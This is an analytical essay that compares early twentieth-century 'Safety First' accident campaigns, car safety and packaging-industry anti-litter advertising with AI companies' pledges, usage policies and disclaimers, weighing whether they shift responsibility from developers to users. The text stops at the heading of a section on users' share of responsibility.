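# Do AI safety pledges shift responsibility from system design onto users?

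## The Safety First campaigns and why they were criticised

AI companies publish safety pledges. They also set rules for users, warn them that answers may be wrong, and attribute much of the harm from their systems to misuse, meaning use against the maker's rules or intentions. The question is whether these practices shift responsibility from the people who design a system to the people who use it. Critics said that "Safety First", the accident-prevention campaign that American and British employers ran from about 1910, shifted responsibility in a similar way.

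### Why accidents were cheap

Around 1900, American workers in dangerous trades were much more likely to die on the job than British workers in the same trades. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, the economist Mark Aldrich (2001) puts the death rate among American miners in 1900 at about 300 a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about nine a century later. On the railways, 7.35 of every thousand American trainmen died at work in 1901, compared with 2.21 per thousand in Britain. Aldrich attributes the gap partly to geography and wages. Labour was expensive and distances were long, so American companies built their lines cheaply, with few signals, and ran mostly freight. Freight crews had to step between moving cars to couple them and ride the cars to work the brakes.

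The law gave employers little reason to change this. An injured worker, or the family of a dead one, could collect damages only by suing and proving that the employer had been negligent, and the employer then had three defences:

- **Assumption of risk:** by taking the job, the worker had accepted its ordinary dangers.
- **The fellow-servant rule:** the employer did not answer for an injury that another employee had caused.
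- **Contributory negligence:** a worker who was even partly at fault recovered nothing.

According to surveys from about 1900 that Aldrich cites, families received compensation for only about half of the workers killed, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

Crystal Eastman (1910) gives an example in *Work-Accidents and the Law*, a study of a year's deaths around Pittsburgh. In October 1906, a floor stacked with bags of grain collapsed on a labourer she calls Adam Rogalas, who earned $1.60 a day. A building inspector testified that the supports were obviously inadequate. The company's claim agent offered $400 to the widow, who had four children and was expecting a fifth. She refused and sued for $20,000. When the case finally came to trial, the court instructed the jury to find for the company.

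Contributory negligence also gave employers a financial reason to blame the worker. An employer who could show that a dead man had been careless owed the man's family nothing. It is not surprising, then, that when Eastman asked Pittsburgh's managers and claim agents about accidents, almost all of them told her that 95 per cent were due to the carelessness of the man who got hurt.

### From Chicago to the Great Western

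Ralph Richards started Safety First on the Chicago and North Western Railway in 1910. He had set out the thinking behind it four years earlier in *Railroad Accidents* (Richards, 1906), which the Association of Railway Claim Agents published. Citing federal returns, he reported that 3,632 railway employees, about one in 360, were killed in the year to June 1904, and one in 19 were injured. He observed that the railways had installed safety appliances and improved their track since 1898, but accidents had still risen faster than earnings. From this he concluded that "it is the man, not the safety appliance" on whom prevention depends.

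Richards was less one-sided than that line suggests. His four classes of accident include those caused by management's lack of care, foresight or supervision. When a train left the rails on a hill where crews habitually ignored the speed limit, he held the dispatcher as guilty as the driver, because the dispatcher's own train sheets recorded the speeding every day. Still, he blamed thoughtless employees for the large majority of accidents, and most of the book consists of cases in which somebody should have taken more care.

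Within three years the idea had spread to railways with about 70 per cent of American mileage, according to the historian Mike Esbester in *Reinvention, Renewal, or Repetition?*. Steelmakers had begun something similar on their own. *Safety Movement, Employment Management, and Labor* (Tsuguyoshi Ueno, 1994) describes a safety committee that started work in 1908 at the South Works of the Illinois Steel Company, a subsidiary of U.S. Steel, under inspectors known as "safety men". The efforts of such men led to the creation of a national body in 1913, which took the name National Safety Council a year later.

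The campaigns combined publicity with a suggestion scheme. *Safety First?* (1915), by an American railwayman writing as Fullstroke, describes the railway version. A small tin box of blank cards hung beside the register in every roundhouse, or engine shed. Employees who noticed a defect along the line wrote it on a card, and a committee of minor officials reviewed the cards once a month. Steel companies sometimes filled a committee entirely with foreign-speaking workmen, who were to spread caution among the other immigrants. Jason Crawford's essay *How factories were made safe*, which draws on Aldrich's research, mentions cartoons about the misadventures of "Otto Nobetter" and contests in which teams competed for the lowest injury rate. Firms also taught particular techniques, such as how to pile materials, climb down a ladder or sharpen a knife.

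Britain's Great Western Railway took up the campaign in August 1913, after writing to American railways for information. British lines had reason for concern, as an average of 485 employees were killed and 20,737 injured each year between 1900 and 1913. Until then the company had relied on circulars and on a Rule Book laid out like a statute. Now its staff magazine carried chatty articles with paired photographs showing the wrong and right ways to do a job. From 1916 the company wanted its men to carry a token the size of an old penny, bearing the words "Is It Safe?", so that they would see the question whenever they reached for change.

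Esbester found that the campaign presented the same message in a new style. Rule 24(a) of the 1905 rule book had already told employees not to expose themselves to danger, a rule so broad that nearly any injured employee could be said to have broken it. The campaign's first articles repeated that rule. In October 1913 the magazine told readers that management could only "point out the 'safety' method. It's up to you to adopt it."

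### Guard the machine or warn the man

*Safety Movement and Industrial Relations* (Ueno, 1996) describes a disagreement within the American movement between engineers and safety men over how to prevent accidents. The engineers held that only safety devices could prevent them. The safety men, many of whom had no engineering training, replied that guarding dangerous places would prevent only a few per cent of accidents, and that the great majority called for education against carelessness.

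In today's terms, the safety men favoured behavioural controls, such as training, rules, warnings and threats of punishment, which work only if people act differently. The engineers favoured engineering controls, which are changes to the machine, the system or the surroundings that reduce harm without relying on each person's care.

Early factories drove their machines from long revolving shafts, and bolts called set screws held the pulleys in place. If the head of a set screw stuck out, it could catch a worker's sleeve and whirl the worker around the shaft. Eastman records several such deaths. In one, a carpenter she calls Joseph Karlick was putting up a guard rail and platform beneath some shafting when a set screw caught his coat.

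Suppose the owner of such a shaft hangs up a sign telling workers to stop it before working nearby. The sign protects a worker only if, every time, he sees it, can read it, remembers it and is willing to hold up production. Many Pittsburgh labourers could not read English, and Eastman lists the lack of warning signs in foreign languages among the frequent causes of accidents. Covering the screw instead would protect tired and new workers as much as careful ones.

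Occupational safety later turned this reasoning into a ranking, the hierarchy of controls. It ranks eliminating the hazard as the best measure, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering a barrier, instructing people and, last, giving them protective equipment. For the shaft, elimination means giving each machine its own electric motor, so that no shaft runs overhead. Substitution might be a screw whose head lies flush with the metal. The cover is the engineering control, the sign is instruction, and a close-fitting jacket would be the protective equipment. Measures near the bottom rank low because they depend on somebody doing the right thing every time.

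The engineers could already point to a success on the railways. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and air brakes on trains. Aldrich's figures show that deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. Some of that fall came from equipment the railways had begun fitting before the law because it also raised productivity. The death rate of trainmen from all causes fell much less, from 8.52 to 7.35 per thousand, because couplers don't prevent collisions or falls from car roofs. Richards had this smaller decline in mind when he gave up on appliances.

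The safety men also had arguments for educating workers. One steel company found that employees in their first thirty days had accidents at twelve times the company average, and even with guards on the machines, newcomers had to learn where to stand when a crane was moving. Guards also required some cooperation, because workers who found them a nuisance got around them. Ueno reports that some engineers, notably electrical engineers in the steel industry, gradually accepted that education worked.

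### What the critics objected to

Eastman was criticising the 95 per cent belief that carried over into Safety First, not the campaign itself, which Richards launched after her fieldwork ended in 1908. She went through the coroner's records of all 526 work deaths in Allegheny County between July 1906 and June 1907 and, where she could, interviewed witnesses and consulted employers' files. She found enough evidence to say where responsibility seemed to lie for 410 of the deaths, which came from 377 accidents.

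| Where the evidence pointed | Fatal accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the employer or those in authority | 113 | 30% |
| Only to the dead or their fellow workers | 105 | 28% |
| To both | 60 | 16% |
| To neither | 99 | 26% |

Even on the widest reading, workers had some part in 44 per cent of the accidents, less than half the share the managers claimed. Eastman then looked at what "carelessness" covered. The person killed bore some responsibility in 132 of the 410 deaths. Of those 132 people, 22 were new to the job, 13 were boys, four had a physical weakness and eight had been drinking. The other 85 deaths, 21 per cent of the total, came from carelessness in the ordinary sense. She attributed many of these to long hours, heat, noise and speed, or to a trade in which men had to take risks a hundred times a day and could hardly be expected to avoid unnecessary ones.

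She gives an example of how loosely companies used the word "carelessness." A foreman regularly let fourteen-year-old Alfred Hopkins put a slipped belt back on a shaft. One day, when the boy was alone in the room, the belt caught him, carried him round the shaft and killed him. Asked for the cause, the company replied that the shaft was more than eight feet above the floor, "so accident must have been due to carelessness."

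Her numbers are rough, and she offered them as indications rather than proof. The coroner's records were thin, and she covered only fatal accidents. She blamed the employer when a chain broke, even if no inspection could have found the flaw, and blamed the worker when a newcomer's ignorance caused the accident. The largest bias was probably against the workers. Most witnesses were employees of the company, often including the dead man's own superior, and it was safest for them to say the accident was his fault.

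Even for accidents that were wholly the workers' doing, she recommended remedies that went mostly through the employer: keeping boys out of the mills, keeping newly landed immigrants out of jobs where ignorance could kill, shortening hours, and slowing the work. She also accepted that an employer could make workers less reckless by changing the attitude to safety in the plant, and gave a steel company's educational campaign as an example. She objected to explaining an accident only by the victim's conduct, because that left the shaft uncovered, but she did not object to teaching people to be careful.

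Five years later, Fullstroke made a different complaint, about a management decision that crews could not undo by being careful. Since 1898, he explained, railways had been buying heavier locomotives and joining more cars into each train, because fewer trains needed fewer men. Trains had grown from 40 cars to 125, and were now about a mile long and weighed between 5,000 and 6,000 tons. Many of the cars ran on cast-iron wheels that broke in cold weather, and two or three engines could pull hard enough to break the drawbars between the cars. When a part broke in the front half of a train, the cars behind kept moving and piled up across every track, including any that carried a passenger express.

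He wrote that more "Safety First" signs went up after each such wreck. The report cards, he argued, could not fix the problem. If someone reported a nail sticking out of a wall, the company would go after it "with a brass band", but a card that threatened a profitable practice never reached the committee. He thought the proper slogan was "Dividends first". His article is a polemic in a socialist magazine. It gives no accident figures, and the buried express was only his forecast. But he identified a weakness that existed whether or not workers were careless, which was that the people who ran the reporting scheme decided which hazards it could consider.

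British railway unions had been making a related complaint for years. They wanted American-style automatic couplings, which the companies' own association estimated in 1899 would cost several million pounds. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) traces what happened to this demand. In 1906 the government set up a committee, with union and company members, to test safety appliances. By the end of 1907 the committee had dropped automatic couplings as impracticable, and a union newspaper later said that if its purpose had been to smother the agitation, it had largely succeeded. The unions pressed for a Royal Commission on employees' safety throughout 1913, and the Great Western began its Safety First campaign that August. The government eventually conceded a lesser inquiry, which never reported because war broke out.

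Esbester interprets the campaign as a cheap, highly visible way to forestall legislation. He infers this motive, since the surviving papers contain little about cost, but the sequence of events and the outcome both support it. In their returns, the companies for decades blamed employees' carelessness for over 95 per cent of casualties, while the state's inspectors put the figure at about 90 per cent. By 1922 the Ministry of Transport was also saying that only education could bring improvement. Esbester quotes Aldrich's similar judgement that on American railways the movement gave companies "a shield to fend off increasingly expensive and intrusive government regulations".

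### Heinrich's 88 per cent

H. W. Heinrich's 1931 textbook *Industrial Accident Prevention* attributed 88 per cent of accidents to people's unsafe acts, 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2 per cent to unpreventable causes. The 88 per cent figure did more than any other to sustain the safety men's view. The book went through four editions, and safety professionals were still quoting the ratio eighty years later.

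Fred Manuele (2011) criticised the derivation in *Reviewing Heinrich*. Heinrich had drawn 12,000 cases from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He assigned each accident to either a person's unsafe act or a mechanical condition, never both. When an accident had several causes, he chose the first proximate cause that was also the easiest to prevent. His method would have assigned the death of Karlick, the carpenter, to a single cause, whereas Eastman counted it against both Karlick and the company. Karlick could have asked for the shaft to be stopped, and the company had broken Pennsylvania law by leaving the screw uncovered.

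A study of 91,773 injuries reported in Pennsylvania in 1953 found that hazardous conditions played a part in 92 per cent of the non-fatal cases and unsafe acts in 93 per cent. When investigators may record both kinds of cause, they find both in nearly every accident, so Heinrich's 88 per cent looks like a result of the rule for recording causes rather than a finding about workers. Nobody can check this against Heinrich's files, which have never been found. Even the men who prepared a fifth edition of his book had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele also doubts that the files could have supported the ratio, since in his experience insurance claims rarely record causes.

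His practical objection is that the number makes a cheap response look like the correct one. A supervisor who believes it will retrain the worker or repost the procedure without changing the system. Another critic, quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, remembers an insurance broker telling managers in a sales pitch that unsafe acts caused 85 to 95 per cent of accidents. Some who once agreed seem to have changed their minds. Manuele cites Thomas Krause, a leading advocate of behaviour-based safety, who repeated a figure of 80 to 90 per cent in 1990 but by 2005 was calling the division between behaviour and equipment unhelpful and possibly harmful.

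Heinrich himself wrote that the initiative and the "chief burden of activity in accident prevention" lay with employers. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (2019), Carsten Busch asks whether Heinrich's modern critics, who insist on finding out why an action made sense to the person who took it, have tried to understand Heinrich in the same way.

### What managers did while the posters went up

Critics of Safety First have to address more than its slogans. In *Safety First* (1997), his history of the movement, Aldrich argues that it reversed earlier attitudes by making managers as well as workers responsible for accidents. A generation before, neither group had thought it management's job to provide a safe place to work.

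The largest firms did spend money on machines. U.S. Steel's central safety committee, founded in 1908, could inspect plants and set rules, and the company spent about $750,000 a year on improvements, according to the US Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*. An inspector at one of its subsidiaries, Carnegie Steel, told Eastman that he had made 2,000 recommendations in seven months. Across industry, engineers enclosed gears and belts, put railings on walkways, and built interlocks that kept a machine from starting while its guard was off. They moved power levers so that an accidental knock would switch a machine off instead of on. Buyers began to prefer guarded tools, and eventually manufacturers sold only those. The report *Safety and Production* later described the movement's first years as a time of easy results, when firms were clearing up bad conditions that had built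 up through neglect.

In steel, Aldrich's figures show that injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, while the death rate dropped by about two-thirds. The chemical company DuPont cut its injury rate by 96 per cent between 1912 and 1937. The Safety First movement was not the only cause. Workers also changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new, and electric motors replaced drive shafts and belts. After allowing for turnover and shorter hours, Aldrich credits safety technology and practice with a fall of 3.7 per cent a year from 1926 to 1945, or about half over the whole period. That estimate does not separate the effects of machine guards and posters, which firms introduced at the same time. Modern trials of workplace controls have since tried to separate them.

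Aldrich argues that firms that had neglected safety for decades suddenly took an interest mainly because accidents became more expensive. In 1908 a federal law cut back the legal defences available to railways in interstate commerce, and a death that had cost a company perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. New York passed the first state workers' compensation law in 1910, and forty-four states legislated between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws the employer paid for any injury at work on a fixed scale, whoever was at fault, except in cases of wilful misconduct. In exchange, the worker gave up the right to sue. A company could no longer save money by proving that a worker had been careless. It had to reduce injuries, and the cheapest way to do that might well be to install machine guards.

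The pattern among firms fits this account. Large companies often insured themselves, so they saved money on every injury they prevented. Small firms bought insurance and at first paid much the same premium whatever their safety record. Aldrich finds that the new compensation laws had little effect on them. Small firms also had fewer engineers, so the premium may not be the whole reason. The timing fits less well. U.S. Steel's programme came before the laws, and the Department of Labor's history attributes it to bad publicity, growing unions and weaker competition, which left the company with money to spare. Crawford gives a steel injury rate of 80.9 per million hours for 1907. If that figure is comparable with Aldrich's later ones, about half of the industry's improvement came before most states had a compensation law.

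Workers also did not always support safety measures. Among more than 50,000 strikes recorded in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, Aldrich found only eleven in the building and coal trades that were directly about safety. In coal, at least six strikes were against safety measures, five of them over a new safety lamp. Some men saw caution as cowardice, and others resented being told how to do a job they knew. These attitudes were a reason for training and persuasion, which an employer could support without wanting to blame anyone.

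### How far the criticism is fair

The critics were right to reject the claim that careless workers cause nine in ten accidents. It failed whenever someone counted accidents in a way that allowed for more than one cause. The critics were also mostly right about the British railways, where the campaign took the place of a device that the companies knew about but did not want to buy. Their case against the big American manufacturers is much weaker, because there the slogans came alongside machine guards, safety engineers and a requirement to pay for every injury.

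Britain's experience also shows that making employers pay for injuries does not by itself produce an expensive redesign. It encourages whatever prevention costs less than the injuries. Compensation had been automatic in Britain since 1897, and in 1913 the Great Western paid its injured employees just under £32,000. A magazine campaign was cheap compared with that sum, but new couplings would have cost the industry several million pounds, and collieries owned many of the wagons and refused to convert them. The American railways had needed an Act of Congress, as well as employer liability, to bring about their redesign.

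Much of the old argument made no progress because people used "responsibility" in three senses. It can mean *duty* (who must prevent the harm), *blame* (who is at fault once the harm has happened), or *cost* (who pays for it). In the Pittsburgh of 1906 the law tied cost to blame, so a careless worker's family bore the loss, and the employer had little reason to take up the duty. Workers' compensation moved the cost to employers without settling who was at fault. After 1897 the Great Western paid the cost, but it blamed the worker and told him that the duty was his too. Eastman blamed workers alone for more than a quarter of the fatal accidents but still placed most of the duty on employers. A person can therefore accept that a user behaved badly without deciding who should have prevented the harm or who should pay for it.

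The documents that AI companies write need the same care, since each kind can place duty, blame and cost differently. A *safety pledge* is a developer's public promise, made alone, with other firms or to a government, about how it will make or release AI safely. It appears to be the reverse of the token in the railwayman's pocket, because the party making the promise is the one that designs the system. A *user agreement* is the contract a person accepts in order to use an AI service, including any usage policy that forms part of it, so it more closely resembles the Rule Book. A *disclaimer* is either a notice that output may be wrong or unsuitable, or a contract clause that refuses a warranty (a legally binding promise about quality). The notice works like the sign beside the shaft, while the clause affects who pays.

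## The argument that AI developers are repeating the pattern

In 2025 and 2026 several writers accused AI companies of doing what Eastman's managers did, which was to explain harm by the conduct of the person closest to it. Their case has six premises:

1. The developer decides how to train a model, which settings it starts with, and when to release it.
2. The user can neither inspect these decisions nor change them.
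3. Whoever has the most control over a hazard has the first duty to reduce it.
4. In public, developers nevertheless explain harm by what users did: they misused the system, relied on it too much or failed to check its answers.
5. This explanation weakens the pressure on developers to redesign.
6. Hazards that developers could have removed therefore stay in place.

The third premise is a moral claim, and the other five are factual claims that evidence could disprove. Someone who thinks adults should be responsible for the risky tools they choose could reject the third premise, accept the rest, and find little to object to.

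The first two premises are mostly true of people who use a chatbot through an app or website. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a review of contracts for generative AI services, found that every contract it reviewed made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, although users could reach the model only through the service. The premises fit other cases less well. Some companies publish models for download, and anyone with the skill can retrain one to remove its safeguards. A *deployer*, meaning a firm that puts a model into a product or service, also chooses settings and decides who gets access. Developers' understanding is limited too, since they can test and retrain a model without being able to say exactly why it gave a particular answer.

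### What the critics point to

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, make the broadest version of the argument. They cite, for example, the notice under ChatGPT's answers that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. In their view, this leaves users to verify the answers, even though false statements are a by-product of how language models work and chatbots deliver them in a confident tone. They also criticize companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. Character.AI reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice. They ask why teenagers can freely use an app that misleads people so easily that it needs such a warning, and add that Replika had not yet introduced an effective age check.

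People who make this argument also apply it to energy. Published figures usually give the electricity used per query, and after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on the cost of users' politeness, some people called on users to stop thanking chatbots. But the company decides how large a model to train. This example is weaker than the companion-app one, because electricity per query is also a normal measure of efficiency.

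Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, discuss a rule in OpenAI's usage policies that told people not to use ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. When OpenAI updated the policies in October 2025, some users feared that the chatbot would stop answering such questions. OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied that the rule was not new and that "Model behavior remains unchanged." Muldowney and Bender conclude that OpenAI wanted protection from liability while it kept earning money from people who asked for advice. OpenAI did prohibit a use that its product still allowed, instead of changing the product. But Singhal also distinguished replacing a professional from helping people understand health and legal information. A chatbot that refused every medical question would withhold useful answers as well as dangerous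 ones.

Other critics object to what companies say after something has gone wrong. Ashraya Kannan (2026), in *When AI Platforms Blame Users, Who Is Responsible For The Harm?*, criticises Elon Musk and his company X for blaming users when their chatbot Grok produced illegal or abusive content. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, discusses a German case in which Google argued, unsuccessfully, that its advice to double-check AI answers freed it from liability for false ones. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company alleged in its defence that he had misused ChatGPT.

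These examples involve different kinds of responsibility. A notice under an answer makes the user responsible for checking it, without assigning blame. Musk's statements do assign blame, and Google's defence was about cost. Critics picked out these examples, and none of these writers counted how often companies attribute an incident to the user's conduct and how often to their own design. The examples therefore show that the fourth premise is sometimes true, but not how common the practice is.

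### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She names this role after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. This can happen without anyone planning it, because reporters and investigators look first at whoever was at the controls.

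Her first example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming mainly human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

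Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. As the angle grew more extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that certification rules encouraged this focus. They counted an autopilot as working properly if it gave the pilot enough time to take over, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed.

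Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not. Blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, the machine had plainly not done what its designers intended, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard about it.

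An ordinary chatbot error has more in common with the Air France crash. When a model invents a legal precedent, nothing has visibly broken down because its text is as fluent as usual, and the user has already seen a notice that answers may be wrong. The comparison is limited because pilots and reactor operators are trained professionals with a recognised duty to take control, while most chatbot users have had no training. The user may also be the person harmed, as Eastman's dead workers were, whereas no one died at Three Mile Island.

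Sociologists use the word *responsibilisation* for a related process, in which an institution passes a duty to others. Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, applied it to crime control in Britain. Crime rates had stayed high and the police and courts could do only so much, so the government urged householders, shops, manufacturers and others to help prevent crime. The economist George Loewenstein, interviewed in Bittel's *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean blaming individuals for problems beyond their control. Garland's older meaning is useful because it also covers cases that do not favour the designer. For example, a government that asks carmakers to fit better locks is passing a duty to companies that can change the product.

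The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla sees calls for "AI literacy" as responsibilisation in the narrower sense. *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* (Jutla, 2026) responds to a case report about a woman who developed psychosis while using a chatbot. The report suggested that regarding chatbots as godlike might be a risk factor and that better AI literacy might help. Jutla replied that companies encourage this view of their products through conversational interfaces, mystical-looking logos and promises of superhuman intelligence. The patient also had extensive experience with language models and understood well how they worked. Her case shows that knowledge is not always enough, though a single case cannot show that education is useless. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026) similarly argues that users should try to control compulsive use, but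 that appeals to moderation have not been enough for other addictions, which societies also address with age limits and advertising restrictions.

Elish and Garland describe how responsibility moves, and Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater argue that companies move it deliberately. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) contrasts two ways of seeing a social problem. In the individual frame, or i-frame, the problem is people's weakness, and the remedy is to help them choose better. In the system frame, or s-frame, the problem is the rules and institutions people live under, and the remedy is usually a law or a tax. Chater and Loewenstein place legal disclaimers in the i-frame.

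Chater and Loewenstein's leading example is the carbon footprint. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted a calculator that told people how much carbon they produced, and nearly 300,000 people completed it in 2004. The two researchers argue that companies that benefit from the existing system present a problem as one of personal responsibility, and behavioural scientists then devise measures to help individuals. Because these measures are cheap, politicians hope they will make regulation unnecessary, but the results disappoint. Meanwhile, according to the researchers, the companies lobby over regulation because they know it matters more than the measures aimed at individuals.

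The two men include themselves among the scientists who helped. They cite a review of 126 trials by two American "nudge units", government teams that try to change behaviour through small adjustments such as reminders and default options. The trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges reported in academic journals.

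Chater and Loewenstein's distinction does not exactly match the one between behavioural and engineering controls. A filter that a developer voluntarily adds to its chatbot is an engineering control, but it leaves the law and the industry's incentives unchanged. Chater and Loewenstein would ask what makes the company keep the filter when it starts to cost money.

### Carmakers and the driver

Critics also have historical evidence from two industries that came after the railways and steel mills. The first is the car industry, which campaigned to change the public's view of pedestrians. Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* describes the spread of the word "jaywalker" as part of that campaign. American safety advocates later called the driver "the nut behind the wheel".

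In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the focus on drivers. He argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars but preferred to sell styling. One engineer told Nader that chrome trim attracted ten times as many buyers as a good door latch, according to Daugherty's account of the book for History.com. In the 2021 *Unsafe at Any Speed 55th Anniversary Auto Safety Report*, Nader recalled that no engineering school, safety council or law had focused on the vehicle.

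Wetmore (2004), in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*, describes the 1960s dispute over car safety as one between "crash avoidance" and "crash-worthiness". Supporters of crash avoidance wanted to prevent collisions, largely by improving drivers and roads. Supporters of crash-worthiness expected drivers to keep making mistakes and wanted cars that would protect people when they did. William Haddon, a physician in the second group, treated road injuries as a public-health problem. He reasoned that a crash injures people by transferring more energy to the body than it can bear, so car design can prevent injuries even when a crash occurs. According to EBSCO's summary of the period, President Johnson signed a law in September 1966 that required safety standards for new cars, and Haddon became the first head of the federal traffic safety agency.

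The historian John Heitmann still takes something like the older view. In *Automobile Safety*, he writes that safety features have done little to change the number of deaths and injuries, which he attributes to drivers' judgement and behaviour. But even if drivers cause every crash, carmakers still decide what a driver's chest will hit. So Haddon could have agreed with Heitmann about who caused the crashes but disagreed about what to do.

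It is harder to show that carmakers neglected design because they blamed drivers. A history of seat belts for the U.S. Department of Transportation lists the obstacles in 1955 as poor design, high cost, installation problems, no sales effort, inconsistent standards, and consumer misconceptions. Manufacturers could have dealt with most of these, but weak demand was also a problem. Chevrolet outsold Ford when Ford advertised safety in the 1950s, and The Detroit Bureau recounts that people joked that Ford sold safety while Chevrolet sold cars. One year's sales prove little about what buyers wanted, but the joke gave executives a reason to neglect safety that was unrelated to blaming drivers.

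### Packaging firms and the litterbug

The second industry is packaging, where there is better evidence that companies deliberately shifted responsibility onto individuals. On Earth Day in 1971, American television first showed an advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume paddles through floating rubbish, sees a driver throw a bag from a car, and sheds a tear. It ended with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it." The group behind it was Keep America Beautiful, whose sponsors included the American Can Corporation and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company, according to *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from Chater and Loewenstein's 2026 book. The same industry was fighting "bottle bills", laws that give customers a deposit back when they return a container.

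The companies therefore paid for a message about individual behaviour while opposing a specific change to the system. Chater and Loewenstein find the same combination in the plastics industry, which promoted recycling for decades. Internal documents from the 1970s show that the industry knew large-scale recycling would not be profitable. They also report that after San Jose in California banned plastic bags, the number in its storm drains fell by 89 per cent. Industry lobbying has since helped persuade ten states to forbid their towns from passing such bans. Appeals to individuals can also work. In a Copenhagen trial they cite, painted footprints leading to bins cut littering by 46 per cent, but only one other place, Stirling in Scotland, seems to have copied the idea.

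The industry's motive is clearer than the effect of its advertising. Oregon passed a bottle bill in 1971, the same year the advertisement first appeared, and several other states followed. Most states never passed one, but the lobbying alone might explain that.

### Whether blaming people weakens the pressure

The fifth premise depends on the claim that attention to individuals reduces support for changing the system. Psychologists call this *crowding out* and have studied it mostly in research on climate change. Chater and Loewenstein cite experiments in which people who learned about a possible green-energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax. In a Japanese field study, households that had reported their own energy-saving efforts were also less supportive of a tax. But the effect does not seem to be fixed. Loewenstein told Bittel that it disappeared when people learned how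 little the nudge would achieve.

More recent experiments found no such effect. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) first asked 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students to rate ten climate policies. Some saw eight lifestyle changes and two government measures, others saw the reverse, and a third group saw five of each. A second experiment, with about 625 members of the Australian public, was a stronger test for crowding out because one group rated only individual measures and another only systemic ones, all about energy. Whichever measures they saw, participants continued to support systemic policies and assign more responsibility to government than to individuals.

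Maitra and colleagues rely on the climate literature to claim that individual and systemic accounts of responsibility are often mutually exclusive. That claim is too strong, because the literature has results on both sides. Surveys about AI also do not suggest that the public has stopped holding developers responsible. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants often named AI corporations as the most responsible for dealing with harms, because "They built it." Only 11.6 per cent thought that end users should deal with some of them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found more confusion. Many participants held companies responsible, but others blamed the model or the user, and disclaimers made it less clear who was responsible.

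These studies measure public opinion, but a company can escape pressure without changing it. The British railway companies needed only to satisfy a committee and a few ministers. An AI developer might likewise use the language of misuse mainly to influence judges, legislators or its own engineers, and neither the climate experiments nor the surveys tested that.

### A firm can blame users and still redesign

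The main objection to the critics concerns the step from the fourth premise to the sixth. A company can blame users and improve its design at the same time, so one has to look at the product to learn what the company did about a harm. U.S. Steel lectured its workers about caution and also paid for machine guards. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT about two months before it filed its defence in the Raine case. It added them only after the family had sued, so they may reflect the effect of lawsuits more than the company's priorities. Even so, someone who read only the court filing would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had left the design alone.

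To show that blame really replaced redesign, critics would need evidence of other kinds:

- Company records could show that the developer knew about a particular hazard and had a workable fix, with an estimate of what it would cost. Without a known fix, there was nothing for the blame to replace.
- Internal messages could show managers treating a warning or a usage rule as a reason not to make the fix.
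- The timing of changes could show whether blame was useful to the company. If developers repaired similar hazards much faster after courts stopped accepting misuse as a defence, the defence had probably been delaying repairs.
- Lobbying records could show a company paying for user education while opposing a law that would require the design change.

The critics' argument would be weaker if developers fixed hazards just as quickly when they could blame users as when they could not, or if they usually introduced a new rule together with a safeguard that enforced it. In either case, blaming users might still be unfair, but it would not be keeping hazards in place.

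By these standards, the case against the packaging firms is good, because they opposed a known remedy while paying for advertisements about litterbugs. The case against the carmakers is less complete, since weak demand could explain some of the same decisions. Critics of AI developers have collected many examples of language that puts responsibility on users and a few of missing safeguards, such as an age check on Replika. They have not yet produced internal records or a comparison over time that connects the language to the missing safeguards.

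## The argument that users rightly carry part of the responsibility

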